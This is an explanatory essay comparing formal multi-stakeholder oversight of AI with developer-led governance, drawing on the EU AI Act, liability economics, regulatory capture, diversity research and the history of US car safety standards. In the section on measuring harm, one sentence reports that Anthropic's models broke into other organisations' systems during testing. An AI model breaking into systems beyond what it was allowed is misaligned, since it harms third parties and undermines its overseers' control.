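# Does formal multi-stakeholder oversight of AI development reduce harm more than developer-led governance?

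## What is being compared

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers who writes the safety rules for an AI system, who checks that its developer follows them, and who decides when to release it to the public. In September 2023, two professors in Edinburgh, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, compared AI safety to car safety in *A shrinking path to safety*, written for the Edinburgh Futures Institute. They asked whether expert engineers can design a safe car on their own. The British government had just announced an international summit on AI safety and was hiring technical specialists for a Frontier AI Taskforce to assess the most capable models.

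Their answer was no, because they think engineers lack knowledge of how injuries differ between bodies, how drivers behave and what they can see and attend to, and the moral, legal and economic trade-offs in a design choice. They argue that people got hurt when narrow experts decided alone. One example is crash dummies modelled on the average man. Another is pulse oximeters, the devices that estimate blood oxygen, which missed dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the COVID pandemic. They think AI also needs broader expertise, because mixed teams of computer scientists, social scientists, philosophers and civil-society groups built the best tools for finding its faults, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Engineering results also can't settle some of the hardest questions, such as whose values a system should follow, or for whom a "low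 risk" system is low-risk.

This evidence is rather thin. Vallor and Luger chose their examples because narrow teams had failed, and they offer no count of failures by mixed teams for comparison. Their argument is also incomplete, because it concerns what engineers need to know, and a company could hire the physiologists and philosophers and still make every decision itself. The argument needs a further premise to show that outsiders should hold formal powers over engineers, for instance that a company will not act on what it learns when acting costs money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, distinguishes developers' limited ability to understand the external risks of their systems from their misaligned incentives.

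### Two forms of governance

Under developer-led governance, the organisation that builds a system sets its own safety rules, checks its own compliance and decides on release. At a company that sells a chatbot for people who feel ill, for example, staff would write the rule on when the chatbot must send a user to a doctor and test whether it does so, and managers would pick the launch date. *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, by Alyssa Wong, describes real cases, including Google's seven AI principles, which came with a promise to keep AI out of four areas, and Microsoft's published in-house standards.

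Formal oversight means that someone outside the development team examines the work under written rules, with defined powers to see it, report on it, require changes or stop it. It is multi-stakeholder when the developer is joined by several kinds of party with different interests, such as regulators, workers, users, affected people and independent experts. For the same chatbot, a health regulator would have to approve the launch. Before it decided, written rules would entitle nurses, patients' groups and an independent testing laboratory to see the test results and object.

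Many real arrangements fall between the two. Meta funds the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, but the board is legally independent of the company. Wong credits the board with speed, wide discretion and freedom from any single country's rules, but reports the worry that its funding compromises it. *Beyond Training* (2026), an analysis of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, distinguishes the two by legal authority to compel compliance. Industry self-regulation lacks this authority and relies on reputation, contracts and pressure between firms. An industry body can therefore bind its own members, but not a company that stays out or a person who modifies a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. *Beyond Training* rates self-regulation the weakest of its four scenarios, based on a judgement about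 what each makes feasible rather than on measured harm.

### Bindingness and breadth

"Formal multi-stakeholder oversight" combines two properties that can vary independently. Bindingness is the extent to which anyone can force the overseen party to comply, and it ranges from a voluntary promise to a legal duty with penalties. Breadth is how many kinds of affected or expert parties have a real say.

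| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary or advisory** | Government specialists test a model before release, with the developer's consent | A forum of 174 members advises on the European Union's AI Act |
| **Binding** | The European Commission has a general-purpose AI model withdrawn | Residents and officials jointly decide how to spend part of a city's budget |

Pure developer-led governance sits in the extreme corner of the top left cell, where no outsider has any say.

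Two of the four examples come from a single law, the AI Act. It gives the European Commission, the Union's executive, its strongest powers over general-purpose models (those that serve many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots), including the power to compel compliance. The Act also set up a broader body, the Advisory Forum, which only advises. The European Commission reports choosing the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants across civil society, academia and industry. They write opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, another body under the Act. The forum first met on 19 June 2026, according to the Union's Fundamental Rights Agency, a permanent member (FRA, 2026), and the Commission's AI Office began enforcement with national authorities about six weeks later, on 2 August. Because the two started so close together, if harm from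 AI in Europe falls in the years that follow, it will be very hard to tell which of them caused the fall.

The example of oversight that is both binding and broad comes from outside AI. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes arrangements like participatory budgeting, in which ordinary people share decision-making authority, have some power over the agenda, and meet regularly over months or years. The chapter cites research finding that citizens' involvement made water and sanitation projects in urban Brazil more effective and less corrupt. Those are local services, and the people who use them can see whether they work. A general-purpose AI model affects users and non-users in every country, so it is much less clear who would sit on an oversight committee.

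The chapter's three features give a usable test of what a "real say" means, and many participation exercises fail it. Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that when AI companies consult the public, the company usually chooses the questions and keeps the right to judge which answers are feasible. Official bodies can limit participants' control in a similar way. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines a 2025 exercise in which several countries' AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no documented case of Kenya running a model itself. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that evaluators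 who designed the tests without controlling the computers, funding and model access behind them never got beyond partial independence. Counting the kinds of people who take part will therefore tend to overstate how broad the oversight is.

Oversight also differs in how independent the evaluators are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes evaluation by the developer, by its contractors, and by third parties. It treats the diversity of third-party evaluators and their freedom from commercial ties as separate strengths, so a diverse panel paid by the developer has only the first.

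### What an overseer may do

An overseer's powers run roughly from weak to strong.

1. Advising. The overseer gives an opinion, and whoever receives it may ignore it. The Advisory Forum is in this position.
2. Seeing internal information. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do the work, and request access to the model, including its source code, with fines for refusal. Researchers with no such law behind them need the developer's permission. In March 2024, according to the California report, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test AI models in the public interest.
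3. Publishing findings. An overseer who needs the developer's consent to publish can warn only the developer. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes and puts the reports online. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies may still ask it to withhold three items as business secrets, and one of these is the narrative of what happened.
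4. Requiring changes. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act the European Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, or reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has brought to light. The text speaks of requests, but the Act elsewhere attaches fines to ignoring them.
5. Stopping a release, or taking a product back. The same article covers restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it and recalling it. A licence that the developer must obtain before selling anything is stronger still, because then the product stays off the market until the overseer says yes.

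Audits give an overseer more or less power depending on what happens after a bad result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a computer simulation of AI evaluation, gives its regulator tools that range from voluntary commitments through disclosure and commissioned audits to sanctions. In every run it reports, the audits are advisory and cannot block a model's deployment.

### Why the comparison is hard to make

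The harm at issue is unintended, and much of it is external, meaning that it falls on people other than the developer and its customers and the developer does not fully pay for it. An example is a pedestrian struck by an automated car. Judging whether oversight reduced such harm requires knowing what would have happened under the other form of governance. Nobody can observe this, because a developer releases a given model once, under one set of rules. Researchers often compare the years before a new law with the years after it instead, but harm may change for reasons other than the law. Legislators tend to act after disasters, an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one with or without a law, and the technology changes in the meantime.

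Comparing firms introduces a different error. A company that volunteers for outside audits may already have been careful, in which case the comparison wrongly attributes the effects of the company's habits to the audit. Compulsory inspection can bias the result the other way, since inspectors have good reason to start where people have been hurt, and the inspected sites will then look worse than the rest.

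The amount of harm recorded also depends on how hard people look for it. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of studies on preventing blood clots after serious head injury, sorted groups of patients by how their hospitals looked for clots. Where doctors investigated only when they had a clinical reason to, 5.5 per cent of patients had a recorded clot, compared with 15.1 per cent in a group given a routine ultrasound scan on the seventh day and 20.7 per cent in a group scanned twice a week. These were different patients in different hospitals, and each of the two higher figures comes from a single group, so scanning may not explain the whole gap. But ranking the hospitals by recorded clots might well put the one that scanned most often last.

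Scrutiny can also reduce actual harm while increasing recorded harm. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, cites one study in which hospitals with better audits recorded more infections, and two in which infections fell slightly with each further year of surveillance. Another study found no such decline. The benefit was clearest after the fifth year, so a researcher who looked only at the first year could easily have concluded that surveillance causes harm.

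Crash counts for automated driving also depend on how companies collect data. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, and it does not adjust its counts for the number of vehicles or the miles they drive. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites an official investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other after a month, when investigators contacted it. Counts of AI incidents may depend even more on who looks for them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems only after it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models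 hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

Prevented harm is even harder to measure, because it leaves nothing to count. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then dealt with them. This is evidence that outsiders find problems, but it does not show whether the developers would have found the same ones a month later, or whether anyone would have been harmed if they had not.

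### What a convincing study would look like

The cleanest design would randomly assign the form of governance. Researchers would divide a large number of comparable AI products into four groups, one for each cell of the table, so that they could measure the effects of binding powers and broad participation separately. They would define harm beforehand with help from people affected by the products because, as Vallor and Luger note, a device that is accurate on average can fail one group of patients badly. Investigators who did not know which group each product belonged to would search equally hard for harm in all four groups for several years and count it per user or per mile. They would also record what the oversight cost and how long it delayed products.

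The groups would have to be large. If one product in a hundred caused a serious accident each year, a trial with a hundred products would have about one such accident in its first year across all four groups, too few to compare them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states more generally that policymakers cannot rely on studies that are too small and cannot combine studies that define and measure their outcomes differently. Its 33 guidelines concern trials that give some people access to AI and withhold it from others. Randomly assigning developers to groups would be much harder, especially for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which only a handful of companies build. Those companies also compete, so holding one back would change what the others do, and the groups would not be independent.

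Even a perfect trial would mainly provide evidence about its own setting. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of AI-assisted diagnosis, where a good result supports the particular combination of model, doctors and working routine that the researchers tested. Anyone applying the result elsewhere has to explain how the new setting differs and which causes and effects stay the same. A finding about factory inspectors needs the same explanation before it can be applied to a software company.

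Without such a trial, the best evidence will probably come from places where oversight was assigned more or less at random, as when an authority draws lots to choose which sites to inspect. The choice of outcome matters nearly as much. Deaths and hospital admissions are better measures than incident reports because somebody usually records them whether or not an overseer is watching. For example, investigators knew about the death in the second of the two fatal crashes involving Ford's system before the company did.

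## Why outsiders might reduce harm, and why they might not

Theorists give three main reasons to expect outside oversight to reduce harm. First, outsiders may know things that a developer does not. Second, a developer may know about a danger and still leave it alone, because other people would suffer most of the harm. Third, a regulator who deals only with the industry may come to serve it, which is a reason to bring in other groups. The main reason for doubt is that people go without a useful product while the overseers deliberate.

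The argument from knowledge supports breadth. The argument from incentives supports binding powers, and it would hold even if a single official used them.

### Knowledge

Vallor and Luger's view that engineers alone know too little has a well-known counterpart in mathematics. Hong and Page (2004) claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a random group of competent problem solvers can beat a group of the best ones. Their main evidence is a computer simulation in which they placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each "problem solver" was a search rule made of three step lengths between 1 and 12. The rule tries its step lengths in turn, moves ahead whenever the new point has a higher value, and stops when none of the three leads to an improvement.

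The rules in a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. Averaged over 50 trials, the ten individually best rules reached 92.56, and ten random rules reached 94.53. The best rules tended to resemble each other, so they got stuck at the same points. In groups of twenty, the best rules reached 93.78 and the random rules reached 94.72. The gap was smaller because the larger group of top rules was more varied.

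Hong and Page also prove that, for some group sizes, a group drawn at random from a large enough pool of solvers beats the pool's top performers. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes an answer worse; that no solver always finds the best answer; that for every answer short of the best, some solver in the pool can change it; and that one solver is better on average than all the others.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated, because it fails if two answers can have the same value, and trivial once repaired. She illustrates the repaired version with six solvers picked by throwing a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and the theorem's conditions guarantee that all six together succeed. But the best fifty picks out of 10,000 throws will all be copies of the single best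 solver, and fifty copies of an algorithm do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares a whole team with one member working alone. Thompson points out that it has no bearing on hiring, since an employer can't pick fifty people from six applicants.

She also reran the simulation. Groups whose members were chosen to be as different as possible, by Hong and Page's own measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups, and she concluded that randomness explained the result. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) dispute this in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. In their replication, random groups of nine beat the top nine in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs, and groups chosen to cover as many different step lengths as possible did better still. So variety seems to help in the simulation if it is measured by how many different methods the group has.

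But Grim and colleagues found a more serious limitation. The values on the circle are random, so a rule that does well on one circle has no advantage on the next, and they suggest calling the top performers lucky rather than expert. When they gave neighbouring points similar values, skill began to carry over between problems, and once the values varied smoothly enough, the top performers won by a small margin. Random groups regained the lead when the pool of possible methods was much larger. This suggests that an experienced AI safety team may need little help with a familiar kind of software fault, but more with a problem that people could approach in a great many ways. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports a similar division in earlier research, where diversity mattered more for estimating a quantity and individual ability mattered more for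 difficult technical problems.

I would not treat the simulation as strong evidence either way. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that such models do not reliably show when diverse groups do better.

 

Every solver in the simulation also pursues the same goal, whereas a developer, a regulator and a patients' group may disagree about what a good outcome is. Hong and Page limit their claim to differences in how people solve problems, and warn that groups with mixed backgrounds often have more conflict and poorer communication.

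*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), a field experiment, gives more direct evidence about AI. About 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's mathematical ability from the biographical details on a job application. Most of the engineers were attending a university bootcamp, and the others were freelancers. The researchers tested the programs on 20,000 new people whose real test scores they already had, and on pairs of applicants who differed only in gender.

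Researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. One group received training data with a realistic flaw, an unrepresentative sample of people. Another received data without the flaw. The other two received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of them also received a plain-language paper on how to correct for unrepresentative samples.

Better data did the most to reduce bias. About a third of its benefit came from engineers working longer and responding more to incentives when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it, but most did not follow the advice, and their programs turned out worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder.

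Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. Mixed teams may still have an advantage. Men's errors tended to coincide with other men's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy. The comparison by background is weaker evidence than the rest of the study, because researchers can't randomly assign background and only about 5 per cent of the engineers were Black or Latino.

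All the participants were engineers, so the experiment tested diversity within a development team and did not test what rejected job applicants would have contributed. If data matter most, outsiders may be most useful when they can point out who is missing from the data and have it corrected. An order to follow the neglected technical paper would not have helped engineers who failed to understand the method, so its neglect does not clearly support binding rules over advice.

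### Incentives

Even a developer that knows about a danger may not pay to remove it. The traditional remedy is liability, the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that the social goal is to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm, or x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the size of the harm. A firm that always has to pay h in full minimises the same sum, so it chooses the right amount of care without a regulator. This is probably the best theoretical case for developer-led governance.

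Liability depends on the courts making the firm pay. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983; journal version 1984) names four things that decide between liability and safety regulation: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the whole harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, includes the problems of payment and lawsuits in the firm's calculation. The firm minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where x is its spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, q is the chance that someone sues after one, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm h and the firm's assets y.

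An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an AI system has a 2 per cent chance of causing $10bn of harm, and a precaution costing $50m would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. The firm has $1bn, and its victims are certain to sue.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $200m | $50m | $150m |
| Expected payment by the firm | $20m | $5m | $15m |

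The precaution would leave society $100m better off after its cost, but the firm would spend $50m to save $15m, so it does not take it. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, because it can't pay what a court would order. It would need about $3.3bn in assets before the precaution paid for itself. A firm with the full $10bn would also skip the precaution if the chance of a lawsuit were below one in three, as may happen when harm is spread over many people or is hard to trace to its source.

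Courts can offset the chance that a firm escapes a lawsuit by raising damages. If only half of all victims sue, Shavell notes, doubling the damages restores the incentive. Raising damages has no effect on a firm that already couldn't pay them in full. Even a large firm can be in this position, because the possible harm may exceed its assets. If the harm were $1tn and the firm had $10bn, cutting the risk by 1.5 percentage points would be worth $15bn to society but only $150m to the firm.

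Liability also leaves a gap where courts apply a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care. Courts generally consider how carefully the firm acted, not whether it should have done so much of the activity. Shavell mentions research and development as other behaviour that is hard to fit into a standard of care. A developer could therefore follow every accepted precaution and still build more dangerous systems than is good for society.

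The incentive problem is worst for external harm. Customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the firm a reason to make it safer, but people who don't buy the product can't put this pressure on the firm, even if it injures them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes other distortions in frontier AI, including a race for market share and safety research that benefits competitors who did not pay for it. Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, with the insurer as an outside overseer that inspects the firm and sets conditions. But insured firms have less reason to be careful, so insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections more than make up for that. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, which has an interest in this proposal.

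A regulator could require the $50m precaution. Shavell's main counterpoint is that firms often know their own risks better than the regulator does. In his model, the regulator knows how risks are spread across the industry but not each firm's risk, so it has to set one standard for all firms. Low-risk firms then spend too much on care and high-risk firms spend too little.

Now suppose that for every firm whose system could cause $10bn of harm there are nine whose systems could cause only $1bn, and the regulator can't tell them apart. At each of the nine, the precaution would save $15m and cost $50m, a loss of $35m. Requiring it everywhere would gain $100m at the dangerous firm and lose $315m at the others. The regulator would do better to require nothing, but the dangerous firm would then carry on as before. A right to inspect internal tests is valuable here because it might let the regulator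 identify the dangerous firm and leave the other nine alone.

Shavell's solution is usually to combine regulation with liability. A moderate standard sets a minimum for all firms, and liability gives those with higher risks a reason to go beyond it. The combination loses its advantage when firms are so poor, or lawsuits so unlikely, that liability never pushes any firm above the minimum. He also considers the case where the regulator knows something the firms do not. An AI regulator that collects incident reports from every developer could be in that position, even if each developer knows its own model best.

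### Capture

Giving a regulator binding powers gives firms a reason to influence it. In the example, the firm saves $35m by avoiding the precaution, so it could profitably spend up to that amount on persuading the regulator to waive it. The public loses $100m, but if the loss falls on 100 million people, each loses one dollar and has little reason to fight. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery. Officials may depend on the firm for technical explanations, hope to work there later, or hear its side of the argument much more often.

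Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the classic argument for a third party in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They think regulators and firms often do better by cooperating than by fighting over every breach, because a firm that trusts its regulator will disclose problems and fix them without a lawsuit. But cooperation depends on repeated dealings and discretion, which also make it easier for the firm to capture the regulator. Their solution, tripartism, is to give a public-interest group a formal role alongside the regulator and the firm. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in their negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

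The right to sue lets the group act when the regulator does not. A firm that captured the regulator could still be punished, so capturing it is worth less. If winning over the regulator and the group costs $20m each, the firm would have to spend $40m to save $35m, and it would do better to win over neither. A purely advisory seat, such as one on the European Union's Advisory Forum, doesn't provide this protection.

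The firm can also try to capture the group. It may offer the group's leaders funding, access or prestige, and a small charity may cost far less to win over than a government agency. If capturing the group costs $2m rather than $20m, capturing both costs $22m and is profitable again. As a safeguard, Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete to replace it, so that a group that becomes too friendly with the firm risks losing its position.

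This safeguard requires rival groups with enough money and expertise to notice what has happened. That is hard to achieve for frontier models, since understanding a safety test may take specialists whom the developers also want to hire. A group can also be too unwilling to compromise, rejecting settlements that would have reduced harm because accepting them would upset its supporters. And an organised group may represent its members or donors rather than the people most likely to be hurt. Tripartism makes capture harder, but how much harder depends on which group is chosen as the third participant.

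### Delay

Oversight can prevent harm and still leave people worse off if it holds back something useful for too long. Let H₀ be the expected harm without oversight and H₁ the expected harm with it. Let C be the direct cost, including the precautions that the overseer requires, m the months of delay, and B the benefit that the product would have brought each month. If V is the product's total benefit when it arrives on time, society gets V − H₀ without oversight and V − mB − C − H₁ with it. Oversight is worthwhile when the second amount is larger, which means that

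H₀ − H₁ > C + mB.

Oversight has a net benefit only if the expected harm it avoids exceeds its direct costs plus the benefits lost to delay. In the example, oversight avoids $150m of expected harm and the precaution costs $50m, which leaves a gain of $100m. If the product is worth $20m a month to society, a delay of five months cancels that gain. If the inspectors cost another $10m, a delay of four and a half months does.

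This calculation depends mostly on the probabilities, which are largely guesses for new kinds of AI harm. If the true risk were 0.2 per cent and the precaution cut it to 0.05 per cent, the expected saving would be $15m, less than the cost of the precaution alone. If the developer would have taken the same precaution anyway, the overseer prevents no additional harm and any delay is a pure loss.

Developers have reason to overstate the harm from delay. A firm that launches five months late may lose most of its sales to a competitor, but its customers still have the competitor's product, so society loses much less than the firm does. Some benefits are also only postponed, not lost. Officials, however, may be too cautious, because the public can see an accident that officials allowed but not the people an earlier release would have helped. The harm from delay is easiest to express in lives lost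 in two fields, medicines and self-driving cars.

Regulation does not always slow innovation. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) presents a model in which courts make mistakes, and a firm that can't predict whether it will lose a lawsuit may stay out of a market. In this model, safety standards set in advance can encourage useful activity by reducing that uncertainty, and in some situations a firm that complies should be free of liability. This assumes that the regulator can learn something reliable about the risk beforehand, which is easier for a familiar product than for a new kind of AI system.

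*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, 2023), one of two economic models that deal with AI directly, assumes that an algorithm's external effects are very uncertain and that developers do not bear them unless the law intervenes. It finds that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing alone produces the best outcome for society. If testing is cheap, however, combining compulsory tests with liability comes close, even when developers can pay only limited damages. This supports Shavell's preference for using regulation and liability together. But the result depends on cheap tests that reveal external effects, and testing a chatbot before release may reveal little about what millions of people will do with it.

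Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), ask how fast society should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be dangerous. They assume that people learn about the danger over time and that some of the damage may be irreversible. Under these assumptions, adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because it would do more damage if it went wrong.

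In such a model, a delay also gives people a chance to learn before committing, a benefit that the simple condition above leaves out. The size of that benefit depends on how people learn. Waiting is useful if laboratory tests or small trials can reveal the danger. If the danger appears only when very many people use the system, delaying release also delays the evidence, and people may learn more from a limited release under close monitoring than from a longer wait.

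## Car safety in the United States since 1966

American manufacturers decided for themselves how safe to make their cars until 1966, when Congress gave the federal government power to set binding standards. This change makes it possible to compare developer-led governance with formal oversight of the same product in the same country, using road deaths as the main measure of harm.

### Before and after the 1966 Act

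In the early 1960s, car manufacturers chose their own safety equipment, often following standards from the Society of Automotive Engineers, a professional body. Some states had begun to require seat belts, but few people wore them. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) estimates that safety technology saved 115 lives in 1960, when 28,183 people died in cars and light trucks. According to *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017), a history of the federal car safety regulator, people commonly assumed in 1966 that safety did not sell. If buyers won't pay more for a stronger door lock, fitting one only raises the manufacturer's costs.

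Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, was the best-known campaigner for a car safety law. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), he accused manufacturers of putting styling and cost ahead of their customers' lives. Senator Abraham Ribicoff was already holding hearings on road safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president apologised for this before Ribicoff's subcommittee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act later that year, and the first federal standards took effect in 1968.

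Under the Act, the agency now called NHTSA publishes a proposed standard, takes comments from anyone, and then issues a final rule. The rule sets a level of performance, such as the maximum force allowed on a dummy's chest in a crash at a given speed, and usually leaves the design to the manufacturer. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* notes that manufacturers certify their own compliance. They can then sell the car without waiting for approval, because NHTSA has no general power to keep a new model off the market until it is satisfied. If the car later fails the standard or proves to have a safety defect, the manufacturer has to recall and fix it.

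The system is binding but fairly narrow. Campaigners, insurers and injured people can comment on a proposal, petition for a new rule or go to court, but the agency decides. Manufacturers have the same rights and more money to use them.

NHTSA has also changed how it uses its powers. Mashaw and Harfst write that until 1974 it tried to force manufacturers to develop equipment they had not planned to sell. The manufacturers challenged these rules in court before they took effect, and often won. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely given up writing standards and turned to recalls, which judges and politicians liked better. It returned to writing standards around 2000, but mostly required technologies that manufacturers were already installing. In some recent years it has recalled more vehicles than Americans bought new, yet Mashaw and Harfst see no demonstrable effect of recalls on overall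 road safety.

The strength of oversight varied over the fifty years after the 1966 Act, so a comparison of safety before and after the Act mixes several regimes. Slow rulemaking delayed some safety equipment, though no car had to wait for approval. Mashaw and Harfst think NHTSA's deference to the industry's timetable may well have led to deaths, and they give air bags as the clearest case.

Manufacturers also faced non-binding outside scrutiny in the same period. In the late 1970s NHTSA began to publish comparative crash-test results for car buyers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has run its own crash tests since 1995 to encourage designs that go beyond the federal standards, and it attributes safety improvements to both the standards and the ratings. Any estimate of what the law achieved has to separate its effect from the effect of this publicity and from what manufacturers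 would have done anyway.

### How many lives the standards saved

The most detailed estimate comes from NHTSA itself. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, cover cars, light trucks and vans from 1968 to 2019. They credit safety technologies with saving more than 860,000 lives, and attribute 64 per cent of these to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) and the rest to equipment that manufacturers adopted voluntarily.

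| Year | Lives saved by safety technologies | Attributed to the standards | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 812 | 143 | 18% |
| 1986 | 8,573 | 4,370 | 51% |
| 2007 | 30,457 | 20,771 | 68% |
| 2019 | 40,099 | 27,723 | 69% |
| 1968–2019 | over 860,000 | 552,174 | 64% |

The attributed share grew slowly because standards apply only to new vehicles, and old ones stay on the road for many years. It did not pass half until 1986, eighteen years after the first standards took effect.

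The count of lives saved combines NHTSA's census of fatal crashes, kept since 1975, with its researchers' estimates of how much each technology reduces the risk of death. If a device cuts that risk by 20 per cent and 80 people die in crashes despite having it, about 100 would have died without it, so the device saved about 20. Some of these estimates are less favourable. *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) reports that NHTSA found antilock brakes prevented crashes and injuries but not deaths.

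Dividing the lives saved between the standards and the manufacturers is harder, because it requires a guess about what the manufacturers would have done without the standards. Simons and colleagues start with the share of vehicles that already had the technology in the last model year in production before NHTSA formally proposed each standard. They count that share as voluntary, assume it would never have changed, and attribute everything above it to the standard. In their example, 30 per cent of cars comply in the baseline year, 50 per cent in the next year and all of them in the year after, so the share attributed to the standard rises from 20 to 70 per cent.

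For some technologies, it is hard to believe that voluntary adoption would have stopped without a mandate. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid, was in 16.8 per cent of new light trucks and vans in 2004 and 49.4 per cent in 2007. It became compulsory in all new vehicles for the 2012 model year. Freezing the voluntary share at its 2007 level would mean assuming that adoption would have stopped after nearly tripling in three years. Mashaw and Harfst suspect that lawsuits and competition would have brought many of the technologies in NHTSA's recent rules to almost every car anyway.

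A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. A device would save 1,000 lives a year if every vehicle had it, and half already have it. A rule puts it in the other half immediately. Without the rule, manufacturers would have done this ten years later. Over twenty years, the method credits the rule with saving 10,000 lives, but the rule saved 5,000, all in the first ten years.

The method can also understate the effect of the standards. Manufacturers may install equipment before a formal proposal because they expect one, and this counts as voluntary. Simons and colleagues chose 1965 as their starting point partly so that innovations introduced in 1967, such as penetration-resistant windscreens, would count as voluntary, but Congress had already passed the Act by 1967. They also point out that some early equipment may have fallen short of the final standard, in which case the method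 leaves out the improvement the rule produced.

Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. The estimate seems more likely to be too low for the first standards, which manufacturers could anticipate, and too high for the recent ones, which mostly followed industry practice. This matters because recent years account for the largest share of the estimated lives saved.

The agency is also judging its own rules. The study separates the standards' share from the rest, but in its press release about the study, NHTSA credits the standards with preventing all 860,000 deaths. Seat belts and stability control account for the largest gains, and the gains from belts are hard to attribute to federal standards alone. A federal standard can put a belt in every car, but belts protect only the people who wear them, and belt use rose from less than 15 per cent in 1983 to more than 80 per cent by 2007 in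 response to state laws that required it.

The wider fall in road deaths has many other causes. Kahane calculates that occupant deaths per mile travelled in cars and light trucks fell by 81 per cent between 1960 and 2012, and attributes only part of the fall to vehicle technology. Jensen (2018), in *Researcher says auto safety measures prevented millions of deaths*, reports a separate estimate that traffic-safety measures of all kinds, including the enforcement of drink-driving laws, prevented 5.8 million deaths between 1968 and 2015. This estimate is much larger than NHTSA's because it compares the actual record with a world without any of these measures.

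The standards look worthwhile even on much less favourable assumptions. The safety technologies cost about $1.05tn in 2019 dollars, through higher vehicle prices and the extra fuel needed to carry the added weight. By 2019 the average new car had $2,428 of safety equipment beyond what was standard in 1965, which added 239 pounds. Simons and colleagues value the benefits at $17.3tn, including the quality of life that injured people would have lost. The standards account for $586bn of the costs and $10.9tn of the benefits, so the benefits could be overstated tenfold and still exceed the costs. If only economic losses such as medical care and lost work are counted, the standards' benefits are about $2.3tn, which could be overstated threefold and still exceed the costs.

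### Whether drivers took more risks

NHTSA's calculation starts from crashes that happened and estimates how many more people would have died in them without the technology. It would not account for any crashes that happened only because drivers felt safer. The economist Sam Peltzman had raised the possibility of such crashes long before, in one of the best-known attacks on the 1966 Act.

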